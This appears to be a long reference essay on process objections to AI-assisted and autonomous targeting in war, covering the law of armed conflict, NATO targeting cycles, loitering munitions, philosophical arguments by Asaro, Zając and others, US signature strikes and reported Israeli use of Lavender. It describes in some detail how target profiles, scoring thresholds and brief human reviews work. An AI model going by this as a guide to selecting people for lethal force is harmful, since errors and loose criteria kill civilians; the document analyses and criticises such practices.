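# How and why a person becomes a target: process objections to machine-driven targeting

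## Who may be attacked, and how software takes part in choosing them

Process objections to machine-driven targeting concern how and why a person becomes a target in war when software helps make the choice. People who raise them argue that an attack can wrong its target even if the target is a soldier the enemy may lawfully kill, the weapon works as promised, and no bystander is harmed. Much of the public argument about military AI is instead about the danger that machines will hit the wrong people. Better sensors might reduce that danger, but they would not resolve a process objection.

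Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have raised such objections in and around the talks on autonomous weapons that states began in Geneva in 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The objections apply differently to weapons that select and strike targets themselves and to programs that propose targets for people to approve.

### Whom a party may attack

The law of armed conflict, which lawyers also call international humanitarian law, starts from a short list. Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that scrutinises weapons, set it out in a 2019 policy note. A party may attack members of the enemy state's armed forces. It may attack members of an organised armed group, say a rebel army, if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the fighting and not just in the group's accounts or its politics. Everybody else is a civilian. A civilian loses protection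 from direct attack only by taking a direct part in hostilities, and only for as long as that lasts. (Military medics and chaplains are an exception to the rule about armed forces.)

Soldiers are lawful targets because of their status as members of the army, so a conscript may be attacked even while he is asleep in barracks far from the front. Civilians become lawful targets only through their conduct. A shopkeeper who helps to fire a mortar may be attacked while he does it, but not once he is back behind his counter. Fighters in armed groups are targets because of their continuing role, much as soldiers are because of their membership, but these groups often have no uniforms or published membership lists, so the enemy has to infer a person's role from what it has seen him do.

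A soldier also gains protection from attack when he falls into the enemy's hands, is left defenceless by wounds, sickness, unconsciousness or shipwreck, or clearly shows that he means to surrender. Lawyers call such a person *hors de combat* (out of the fight). A related rule, the ban on denying quarter, forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An attacker in doubt about a person must presume that the person is protected, and those who plan an attack must first do everything feasible to verify the target.

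States broadly accept these rules but disagree about how to apply them. Article 36 lists open disputes over what counts as direct participation, what evidence is enough to lift a civilian's protection, and whether a party may kill an enemy soldier who is not *hors de combat* at any time. Lawyers call the last of these the "kill or capture" controversy. It matters to process objections because, if the permission to kill soldiers has no further limit, a soldier who poses no threat has no legal complaint about being killed. Any complaint about how a machine picked him must then rest on something other than immunity from attack.

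The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate to promote international humanitarian law. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) identifies attacks on people as especially hard to keep lawful, because a person's status and protection may change shortly before the strike. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons built for use against people could hit combatants who are wounded, sick or surrendering.

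### How an army narrows the pool

Armies usually choose targets in stages. Under NATO doctrine, staff start with a large pool of candidates and apply one filter after another until a few remain, a procedure called the joint targeting cycle. Sari (2026) takes this doctrine as his model in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Deliberate targeting, the slower version, deals with targets that staff already know exist in the area of operations. NATO's council of member states first decides which sets of targets staff may work on, and the commander gives guidance on the aims of the campaign. Intelligence staff look for people, places and equipment that fit, and build a file on each, recording what it is, where it is, what it does and how much the enemy depends on it. A candidate with an adequate file goes on the Candidate Target List. Quality control then checks how accurate and recent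 the intelligence is.

In the next step, formal validation, reviewers ask whether the candidate is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. Depending on the outcome, the candidate goes on the Joint Target List, the Restricted Target List or the No-Strike List. Staff rank the validated targets, assess whether the expected harm to civilians would be disproportionate, and send the approved ones to the fighting units on a Joint Prioritized Target List. Before striking, the crew must still obtain "positive identification", by eye or by electronic means, that the person or object in front of it is the one on the list.

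Dynamic targeting is used for targets that emerge too late for deliberate targeting. Staff may have known of a target but not found it, or found it but not selected it, or nobody may have expected it. The same filters apply, but more quickly and less formally, in the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Under American doctrine from 2018, which Sari cites, staff might not characterise such targets in the same detail before the attack. A person on foot near a front line will usually fall under this faster procedure, because few infantrymen have a target file.

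An army could in principle hand each of these steps to a machine. Sari finds software in use at every stage from discovery to execution, though no existing system runs the whole sequence. Quality control is among the harder steps to automate, because assessing a source's credibility requires qualitative judgments that are difficult to reduce to rules.

### A man on a road

A drone might film a man walking at dusk along a road two kilometres behind a front line, with a long object on his shoulder. The object could be a rocket launcher or a length of drainpipe.

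An enemy soldier is a lawful target whether he is carrying a launcher or a drainpipe, and so is a member of an armed group who has a continuous combat function. A villager carrying a launcher to a firing position is probably a lawful target until he is done, though it is disputed when direct participation in hostilities begins and ends. A villager carrying a drainpipe is protected, as is a soldier who has dropped his launcher and put up his hands. The object on the man's shoulder is the only thing the camera shows clearly, and it is decisive in some of these cases but irrelevant in others. Article 36 argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to class the person handling it as a valid target, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

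Software can take part in targeting a person in three ways. It may suggest the person to humans as a possible target, match the person to a description and strike, or follow the person after a human has chosen them.

### Software that proposes him

A decision-support system analyses data and gives people assessments, rankings or recommendations, but applies no force itself. Sari distinguishes such systems by the presence of at least one layer of human decision between their output and any physical effect. Project Maven, an American programme, applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images to detect, classify and track objects. Israel's Habsora, or Gospel, reportedly cross-references sources before it generates an alert, for instance by checking that a flagged telephone is at a given address. Another Israeli system, Lavender, ranks individuals.

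Suppose the army watching the road has such software. Weeks ago, intelligence staff and engineers chose which features would raise a person's score and how high the score must be for an analyst to review him. This evening the software finds the long shape in the video and labels it a probable launcher. It also links the man to a phone that has twice been located in a house the army associates with a rocket team, and this moves him near the top of a queue. An analyst opens his entry and looks at the footage. An officer who can approve strikes considers the analyst's report, and a crew confirms that the man in its sights is the one the officer approved as a target.

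The officer decides that the man is a target, but the software first filters which cases the officer sees. Several hundred people were out on the roads that evening, and the officer sees six. Sari observes that automated output sometimes informs a choice that remains substantively open and sometimes leaves the operator only to confirm it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, see a hazard peculiar to software that nominates targets, because it may let people offload the weighty task of deciding who might live or die, which software for sorting intelligence would more often leave with them.

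### A weapon that matches and strikes

The US Department of Defense and the ICRC define an autonomous weapon system in nearly the same terms. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, defines it as any weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can watch and override.

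In the ICRC's version, a person activates the weapon, and readings from its sensors then trigger the use of force when they fit a generalised "target profile". The readings may be of heat, shape, movement, weight or radio signals, and the ICRC's example of a profile is the infrared or radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. A target profile is so a set of measurable features that software treats as the mark of a target. The weapon need not use AI. The ICRC's concern is that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where, so the commander has to assess beforehand whether each strike it might make would be lawful.

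The definition of an autonomous weapon is disputed. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari excludes them, arguing that a mine merely reacts to whatever sets it off and does not choose between possible targets. He reports that participants in the Geneva talks widely exclude them too.

The human acts that count have already happened when the man on the road comes into view. Engineers and intelligence staff have written a profile of an upright human shape, warm, moving at walking pace, with a rigid object more than a metre long at shoulder height. A commander has judged that anyone who fits the profile in a certain strip of land between five and seven that evening will be an enemy fighter. The commander has then launched a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. When the man enters the strip at six, the sensors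 return values inside the profile, and the munition dives on him.

The commander decides to attack targets of a certain description, but no person decides that a particular man is one of them. Software identifies him as a target by comparing measurements with a template, and the commander may never learn that the man existed. If a supervisor is watching and can abort the attack, someone has the chance to spare him, but still nobody has to choose him as a target.

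Weapons have worked this way against objects for decades. The Israeli Harpy flies to a predefined area, compares the radar emissions it detects with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further confirmation. Its profile is good because an air-defence radar is military by nature and few other things emit a similar signal. A long object on a shoulder is a far weaker sign that a person may be attacked, and what makes a person a lawful target (membership, role or participation) has no signature of its own.

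### Software that follows him once a person has chosen

The American directive has a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon system, for weapons that engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This category includes homing missiles and many drones. The ICRC also does not count a system as an autonomous weapon if its autonomy is limited to navigation or to locking on to a target that somebody defined beforehand.

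In this arrangement, a drone pilot watches the man on her screen as he leaves a trench with two others. She judges that he is carrying a launcher and marks him as a target. Jamming then cuts the radio link, and software on the drone tracks him and steers the last few hundred metres. The software determines only how to reach him. The pilot may be wrong about the launcher, but she looked at this man and chose him moments before the strike.

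She can no longer reverse her choice, though. If he throws down the launcher and raises his arms after the link is lost, the drone still strikes him. If a second man crosses in front of him and the tracker switches to that man, the drone kills someone nobody selected, which would count as an "unintended engagement" under the directive.

The category is harder to apply when a person chooses a group. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a general class, such as a model of tank, does not. A July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against one such formation, which scatters to seek cover before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. Similarly, if the pilot had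 marked "the patrol on the road" and the patrol had then mixed with villagers coming home, the software would have had to work out who belonged to the patrol, which is again selecting targets.

The same drone can be used under different arrangements for human control. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each potential target. A change of orders could move the man on the road from one arrangement to another without changing the drone he sees.

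*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further and disputes the boundary between decision support and weapons. It proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The official American wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the 2023 directive.

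### Reported use in 2025 and 2026

Governments acknowledge software that proposes targets but disclose little about how it works. The Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it would field AI-enabled tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. It says its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg reporting, says an unpublished targeting doctrine approved in April describes future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". Just Security cites the war in Iran as a case where AI already automates or advises on parts of targeting. Israel has defended its use of Gospel and says a person must approve any lethal action. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli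 intelligence analysts, and according to Wood and colleagues, the main published accounts date from 2024.

It is well established that autonomous weapons are used against objects. The ICRC describes them as already in service against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. Evidence of their use against people is much weaker. Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, able to find, select and attack targets without an operator, but this is a report from Russia's enemy. In 2021 a UN panel wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes that they acted autonomously.

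The clearest recent example of tracking software in use is Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and keep going after losing the pilot's signal. Ukrainian firms, including TAF Drones and The Fourth Law, now sell "last mile" modules for the same purpose. TAF claims that its module stays precise under jamming and against moving targets.

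## Objecting to the process rather than the result

Suppose the man on the road is an enemy soldier, and the object on his shoulder really is a rocket launcher. In one case, a pilot watches him, judges that he is a fighter and marks him, and her drone kills him. In another, a loitering munition matches him to its profile and kills him at the same time of day, with the same warhead. Nobody else is nearby in either case. The strikes have the same result, so anyone who thinks the munition's strike is wrong in a way the pilot's is not must be objecting to something other than the result.

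This comparison gives a test for distinguishing the two kinds of objection. If a method of targeting produced the same results as an acceptable one, with the same people killed and the same people unharmed, an outcome objection to it would no longer hold, but a process objection still would. The test classifies an objection by the reason behind it rather than its subject. A lawyer who wants an officer to review every strike because officers catch mistakes is making an outcome objection, even though it concerns procedure, since it would no longer hold if unreviewed strikes led to no more mistakes than reviewed ones.

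### The wrong people, or people targeted wrongly

In a 2019 note for Article 36, Maya Brehm distinguishes "targeting the wrong people" from "targeting people wrongly". She thinks objections to targeting people wrongly are more fundamental, because better technology and precautions such as clearing everyone else out of the area do not easily answer them. She groups these objections under four headings: unreasoned, unaccountable, unjust and inhumane.

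Brehm worries that in an unreasoned killing, nobody considers the victim at the time. The people who plan an attack have intentions, but the link between those intentions and what happens to the victim weakens if the victim is only an input to a process fixed beforehand. A killing is unaccountable if nobody can give adequate reasons for it afterwards. Brehm wants a person to be able to explain, briefly and intelligibly, how the features the software measured led to its classification. Without such an explanation, it is hard to review the attack, punish the guilty or tell the victims what happened. She adds that it is unfair to hold someone formally responsible for a system they could neither understand nor adequately control.

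She classes selection by traits such as sex, age or race as "unjust". The law of armed conflict forbids "adverse distinction" among the people it protects, and a profile that treats men of military age as suspect gives them less protection than other civilians. Critics have made this objection to "signature strikes", American drone attacks on men whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose names the attackers did not know. A trait that a person cannot easily change, like sex, is especially hard to justify as a criterion, unlike insignia, which a soldier can take off. She uses "inhumane" for the charge that this way of killing offends human dignity by treating the target as data.

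The Red Cross had taken a similar position a year earlier. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a meeting with independent experts in Geneva, notes that the main ethical argument for autonomous weapons is about results, because precise and reliable weapons might do less harm. The ICRC responds that how a person comes to be killed or injured also matters, "including the process by which these decisions are made". It applies this to both the combatants an army targets and the civilians a lawful attack puts at risk. It expects the lasting arguments to be those that apply to simple and sophisticated machines alike. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2022) repeated the point, warning that autonomous weapons in effect substitute "sensor, software and machine processes" for human decisions about life and death, and asked states for binding rules.

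### A machine that never picks the wrong person

If the arguments hold however good the machine is, they should hold for a perfect one. A perfect munition would never misidentify anyone. It would spare every civilian, every medic and every soldier trying to surrender, and it would hold its fire if the expected harm to bystanders were excessive. Its users would also have good evidence that it was this reliable, because without that evidence they would be gambling with other people's lives, even if every strike turned out well. Nobody has built such a machine and perhaps nobody can, but imagining one helps to separate objections to the process from objections to the result.

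If the machine never strikes the wrong person, there is no reason to fear that it will kill a villager carrying a drainpipe on his shoulder. Most of the complaint about injustice, which Brehm herself describes partly in terms of "unjust outcomes", also no longer applies, because young men would not be killed by mistake more often than anyone else. A smaller complaint remains, because the machine may still miss some of the people it is meant to strike. If its sensors detected tall soldiers more reliably than short ones, tall soldiers would be more likely to die, though nobody would have had a reason to single them out.

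The demand for accountability is much less urgent, since there are no wrongful deaths to investigate. But the dead soldier's family could still ask why the army killed him, and the true answer might be that his measurements fell inside a certain range. A perfect record does not settle whether the army owes them a better answer. The charges that the killing was unreasoned and inhumane never depended on mistakes, so they apply just as much to a perfect machine.

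One might also doubt that "never misidentifies anyone" has a clear meaning. According to Article 36, terms like "direct participation in hostilities" call for value judgements in the circumstances, and legal standards do not determine the right answer in advance. If careful people who know all the facts still disagree about whether a villager is directly participating, better sensors cannot show that the machine classified him correctly, and it matters who has the authority to decide. This is a good argument for disputed cases, but it has little force for clear ones, such as an infantryman in uniform.

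Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, doubts that much of the process objection remains once the machine is reliable. Zając argues that any process which consistently does what legal experts would recommend must be sensitive to the considerations the law makes relevant, so calling it arbitrary is a contradiction in terms. On this view, people who call machine targeting arbitrary are really predicting that it will break the law.

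He is right about one sense of "arbitrary." A lottery is arbitrary because its results have nothing to do with the merits, and the perfect munition is not arbitrary in that way. But people also call a decision arbitrary if whoever imposed it had no authority to do so, however accurate it was. Even if a program sent only guilty people to prison, the prisoners could complain that no court had convicted them.

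Zając also considers other reasons for caring about the process. A machine built to meet the legal minimum might never rise above it, as the best soldiers do. It might break the law less often than soldiers but more horribly, say by deliberately shooting a toddler. And it would never refuse an order, which would remove one obstacle to starting an unjust war. By definition, the perfect munition would not shoot the toddler, but it could still obey every order. Zając classes that obedience as a worry about consequences, and by the test above he is correct. The perfect munition is therefore free of outcome objections only at the level of the single strike, because it could still make bad wars easier to fight.

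### A safeguard, or something more

Some procedures have only instrumental value, meaning that they matter only as a means to a good result. Pilots read a checklist aloud before take-off because it catches oversights, and if a sensor caught them all, dropping the checklist would wrong nobody. A criminal trial catches mistakes too, but many people think it also has some value for its own sake. That seems right, because a mob that hangs a man who did commit the murder still wrongs him, even though it has punished the right person.

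Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, treat human judgement in war much like the checklist. On their view, the rules exist to protect civilians and reduce the harms of war, and human moral psychology, like technology, is "simply a means to those ends". Soldiers panic and take revenge, so a machine without those failings is preferable if it protects people more reliably. The two law professors expect the public to move towards this view as driverless cars and automated surgery prove safer than human drivers and surgeons.

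They allow that there may be something morally troubling about a machine deciding that a person will die, but hold that this concern must give way at some point if the machine clearly kills fewer people. That is fair, because something can be valuable for its own sake without outweighing everything else. Suppose human targeters would kill thirty civilians by mistake in a campaign and machines would kill ten. Insisting on human decisions would then mean twenty more deaths. People who raise process objections usually use the example of a perfect machine to support their case, since it sets aside arguments about error. But the example also maximizes the number of lives lost by insisting on human decisions, because the machine would have spared every civilian whom a human targeter kills by mistake.

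### Asaro's due process argument

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, takes the opposite view. Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology who in 2009 helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that called for talks on banning such weapons. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. His answer to the moral question runs roughly as follows:

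1. Everyone has a right to life, and others may override it only on certain grounds.
2. Before anyone uses lethal force, someone must judge whether those grounds hold in the case at hand.
3. Only a human being can make that judgement.
4. People who hold authority to use force may pass it on only to other responsible people.

It follows that nobody may give a machine the authority to start lethal force without a human decision "in each and every case".

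In war, the law of armed conflict sets the grounds for overriding the right to life. The target must be lawful, and the expected harm to civilians must not be out of proportion to the military advantage. Asaro bases the need for case-by-case judgement on the courts, where judges, lawyers, witnesses and juries all help to work out whether an abstract rule fits a concrete situation. He understands the right to due process as essentially the right to have that deliberation made publicly accountable, which includes being able to question the rule and its application. The counterpart for a soldier is the duty to consider deliberately the loss of life an attack may cause.

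Asaro gives two different arguments for the claim that only humans can judge, and the first is about ability. Under ICRC guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if his act is likely to cause harm of a certain gravity, causes it directly, and is meant to help one party to the conflict at the other's expense. A villager carrying a launcher may meet all three conditions. But he does not meet the third if he is defending his family against an unlawful attack or is caught up in violence between civilians. To tell the difference, an attacker has to understand the villager's intentions and social situation. In 2012 Asaro thought computers might never be able to do this. That argument is now weak, because programs can argue both sides of a legal dispute. It is also an argument about performance, and the perfect machine has the required ability by definition.

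His other argument is that human judgement is "constitutive" of justice, meaning that it is part of what justice is and not merely a way of reaching it. On this view, a correct output from a machine is no more a verdict than a correct guess by a passer-by would be. So there is "no measure of performance" at which he would accept a machine in the judge's place.

Authority in an army passes down from the commander-in-chief to the private. At every level a responsible human holds it, and whoever delegates it must still oversee the person below. A machine cannot bear responsibility, so in Asaro's view it cannot be given authority.

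If a program could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, Asaro would want it to advise soldiers, as long as a person with enough time, training and information made the decision. He thinks this gives armies the benefit of the machine's accuracy without the moral problem of letting it decide. Armies may lose some of that benefit, though, because a person who can overrule a more accurate program will sometimes do so wrongly, and human decisions take time. Anderson and Waxman point out that a shorter gap between identifying a target and striking it leaves less chance for civilians to come near. They cite Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not linger long enough, to hit vehicles accurately in towns, and the United States was asked for drones. But people pilot such drones remotely and decide when they fire, so the case shows the benefit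 of watching a target for longer, not the effect of removing the human decision.

Anderson and Waxman's main reply is that the objection "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not accept". They had made much the same point in a 2012 essay, which Asaro's article answers. He argues that the principle has support in the law of armed conflict, which already presupposes human agents. That law addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it requires them to interpret, weigh and show compassion.

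Asaro has a point that the law addresses people. The American military's law of war manual, which Article 36 cites, says that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons and not on weapons. But a rule that people must decide on attacks does not require them to decide about each person who dies in one. Article 36 notes that most commentators think an attack can include several uses of force against several targets, and artillery crews have long fired at areas without choosing among the people in them. The legal texts give the least support to the words "in each and every case" in Asaro's conclusion.

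### The soldier asleep in barracks

The hardest objection to the argument comes from an ordinary act of war. An army may bomb a building where enemy conscripts are sleeping, and the law does not require anyone to consider them one by one. The bomber's crew doesn't know their names, why they joined, or whether they would have surrendered in the morning. Nobody hears them and they cannot appeal. If everyone an army targets has a right to individual consideration, then either this attack violates the right of every conscript in the building or the right demands very little. The conscripts may be killed because they belong to the enemy's forces, so establishing their membership reliably, by any means, seems to be all the judgment their case requires.

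The objection is weaker against some people's claims to a proper process than against others'. It has little force against the claim of a villager whom software has classed as a fighter, because he is protected and may reasonably demand that anyone about to kill him check first. Nobody knows before the check who is a villager and who is a soldier, so everyone on the road shares this claim until the attacker has found out what they are.

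Article 36 describes how an army could weaken the claim while keeping its error rate low. It might clear an area and treat everyone who stays as a target, or it might issue medics with tags that sensors can read. A villager who stayed behind, or a medic without a tag, would then have to show that he is protected, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. (The red cross on a medic's sleeve only signals the protection that his work gives him.) The villager's claim is strong, but it is mostly about preventing mistakes, so it would give him little basis for objecting to the perfect machine.

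The sleeping conscript cannot complain of a mistake. He does have some rights over how the enemy kills him, as Zając insists, since it may not use treachery or weapons that cause needless suffering. Proposing another such rule is therefore not absurd. But the existing rules limit what others may do to him, and Zając argues that an enemy has a right to be treated in a certain way, not to be thought of in a certain way. If the pilot and the munition would treat the conscript identically, he needs some reason why he has a right to a stranger's deliberation. The analogy with a trial does not supply one, because a trial gives the accused a chance to answer and no targeting procedure gives the target that chance, whether a person or a machine runs it. Arguments from dignity try to supply the missing reason.

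In The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker predicts that armies will prefer weapons that can switch between remote control and autonomous operation. Outsiders would then usually be unable to tell whether a given death had involved the alleged wrong, and he thinks a wrong that is so hard to detect is a poor basis for regulating something as crude as war. He concedes that a peeping Tom who is never caught has still violated his victim's privacy. His argument therefore casts much more doubt on our ability to enforce the conscript's claim than on the claim itself.

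Members of the society in whose name the army kills can also insist that people who answer to them decide when the state takes a life, even if the conscript has no complaint of his own. Asaro's comparison with courts works best here, because he holds that when a state makes determinations about an individual's rights, its ultimate agents must be human. The ICRC similarly asks whether "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience", phrases that go back to the Hague Convention of 1899, can allow computer-controlled processes to replace human decisions, whether or not the results are lawful. It read opinion polls up to 2018 as suggesting that the public generally opposes autonomous weapons and reacts more strongly to them than to remote-controlled ones.

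The cases of the perfect machine and the sleeping soldier do not defeat this claim, but it is weaker than what Asaro wanted. Citizens could give it up if they came to care more about reducing deaths than about human decisions, as Anderson and Waxman expect, whereas they could not waive a right that belonged to the conscript. The claim also does not obviously require a decision about every individual. It might be enough for a commander to decide on an attack, set its limits and answer for what happens.

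### What a court demanded of human targeters

Israel's Supreme Court has required a case-by-case process for some killings in war. Its judgment of 14 December 2006, *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, concerned Israel's policy of killing people who planned, launched or committed terrorist attacks. The court treated the matter as armed conflict, not ordinary policing. The government argued that such people were "unlawful combatants" whom it could attack at any time. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Israel high court rules on targeted killings of terrorist suspects*, the court held instead that they were civilians, whom the army could attack only while they took a direct part in hostilities.

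It did not forbid the policy, however. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israeli Supreme Court Approves Restricted Targeted Killings*, the killings could continue if the security forces examined each case on its merits. The army must have well-founded information that the person belongs to the class it may attack. It may not kill him if it can use less harmful means, such as arrest. The expected harm to innocent civilians must not be out of proportion to the military advantage. After the strike, there must be an investigation into whether the army identified the right person and how it carried out the attack, with compensation for innocent victims in some cases.

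Most of these rules guard against mistakes and excessive harm. The rule about less harmful means also protects a man whom the army has correctly identified as taking part in the fighting. He keeps a claim not to be killed if soldiers can reasonably arrest him, which the sleeping conscript does not have on the usual view of the law. The investigation afterwards serves the victim's family and the public, as well as improving the army's future accuracy. The judges were ruling on human planners, so their decision does not settle whether a machine could do the examining.

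The model may not apply to battle between armies, mainly because it assumes that the target is a civilian, so somebody has to find out what he has done, and when. A uniformed soldier can be targeted for membership alone. The duty to prefer arrest also assumes that arrest is possible, which it may be where an army controls the ground but seldom is across a front line. An army that plans to kill one named man can study him for weeks and investigate his death, but a brigade under attack faces hundreds of strangers and could not investigate each of them.

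Wars against armed groups fall in between. An attacker has to infer each fighter's role from his conduct, much as the Israeli army had to. Lawyers who hold that a fighter with a continuous combat function is a lawful target at all times would drop the court's rule that he may be attacked only while he is participating, and perhaps the preference for arrest. They would still need well-founded information that a particular man has such a function, which software like Lavender is supposed to provide.

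## Being chosen because one fits a profile

No sensor can detect membership of an armed group, so anyone who uses camera and phone network records to pick fighters out of a population needs a rule for inferring a person's role from those records. If the rule is bad, it will misidentify people even when the records are accurate. Armies used rules of this kind before they had software to apply them.

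### Signature strikes

The United States carried out two kinds of drone strike against suspected terrorists. In a "personality" strike, it attacked someone it had identified, such as the American-born Anwar al-Awlaki, whom it killed in Yemen in 2011. In a "signature" strike, it attacked people whose names it did not know because their behaviour matched a pattern it associated with terrorist activity. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller drew this contrast in a lecture that UCLA reported. People, not software, decided whether the behaviour matched the pattern, and people intervened before and during every strike.

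Heller thinks most American drone attacks were signature strikes. His blog post announcing his study of them, *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012), cites a Reuters report on the 500 "militants" whom drones killed between 2008 and 2010. Only 40 of them (8 per cent) were leaders or organisers senior enough for the Americans to have known who they were. The Americans probably did not know who the other 460 were, though low rank does not prove that a man was unidentified.

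Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, examined each signature and found that the law of armed conflict permits some of them. A man who is planning an attack or handling explosives is a lawful target because of what he is doing, so the attacker does not need his name. Other signatures are unlawful however clear the video is, because they describe nothing that the law treats as a ground for attack. These include being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity and associating with known militants. A third group of signatures, such as armed men travelling towards the fighting, may be lawful, but the attacker needs further evidence, which Heller thought the United States was unlikely to have before it struck.

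A signature can therefore fail because it is not a lawful basis for killing, or because there is too little evidence that a person fits it. Technology helps only with the evidence. A better camera may show whether a man is holding a bomb, but living near militants would still not be a lawful reason to kill someone.

The definition of a fighter also affects how many mistakes an army finds afterwards. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The newspaper was describing a way of counting casualties, but Heller took it to be the definition of "combatant" behind the strikes. Even if it was only a way of counting, it would have hidden errors, because a farmer whom the Americans had mistaken for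 a fighter would have been recorded as a fighter, making their error rate look lower than it was.

### How Lavender reportedly chose people

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, reported that the Israeli army was using Lavender in Gaza to pick out members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such tools during the war and spoke anonymously. They said that the army depended almost completely on Lavender in the war's first weeks, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

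The army needed so many names because its policy had changed. In earlier wars, according to the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could bomb at home even with civilians around him. Officers had to cross-check the evidence of his seniority, find his address and establish when he was home. They could do this for a few dozen men. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a human target, whatever his rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior men, so it didn't know who they were.

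Lavender was software meant to find militants, using data from the mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The army supplied information about known operatives, and the software identified characteristics they shared. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

The full list of features Lavender uses is not public. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine that uses hundreds or thousands of features. His examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. People choose the features at first, and later the machine identifies others itself. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), Human Rights Watch found the same kinds of features in Israeli military publications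 but cautioned that Lavender's precise inputs were not fully accessible.

These clues might work in peacetime, when most people keep their homes and phones. During a bombardment, people move because their houses have been destroyed, and they borrow phones because they have lost their own. If Lavender did use such features, Israeli bombing would have raised the scores of people who were fleeing it.

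Someone has to decide how high a score makes a person a target. A colonel who headed Unit 8200's AI centre said in a 2023 lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". According to B., a senior officer and one of Abraham's sources, this threshold changed during the war, and on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores because superiors were shouting for more. The figure of 37,000 was a peak, and B. said that the number kept changing with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition was broad, the software flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

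Some of the pressure may have come from Israel's political leaders. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a Yedioth Ahronoth account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Those figures covered buildings as well as people, so they don't show that anyone ordered a lower threshold for Lavender.

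The software could also inherit a loose definition of "Hamas operative" from its training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said the examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. Software trained on such people will flag others who communicate as they do, and many of those will be civilians. A programmer might still count these matches as correct because they resemble the training examples.

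About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged about 90 per cent of the selections correct. The army then authorised its sweeping use. According to the sources, its typical errors included selecting militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people who had acquired an operative's old phone.

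After that, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each person and dealt with dozens a day. He checked that the target was a man, usually by listening to the voice, because the armed wings had no women and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. If the target was a man, B. could bomb him once the expected civilian harm had been examined. No check would have caught the error if the man was a civilian.

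The army then usually attacked the men at home at night, with their families present, using other software to detect when they had returned. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, so an error about one man could kill a whole household.

### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israeli military told +972 that it did not use AI to incriminate people. It said that its tools only assisted officers, and that an analyst had to examine each case independently and verify that the target was lawful. It also denied that a kill list existed. In a public explanation that June, it described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence.

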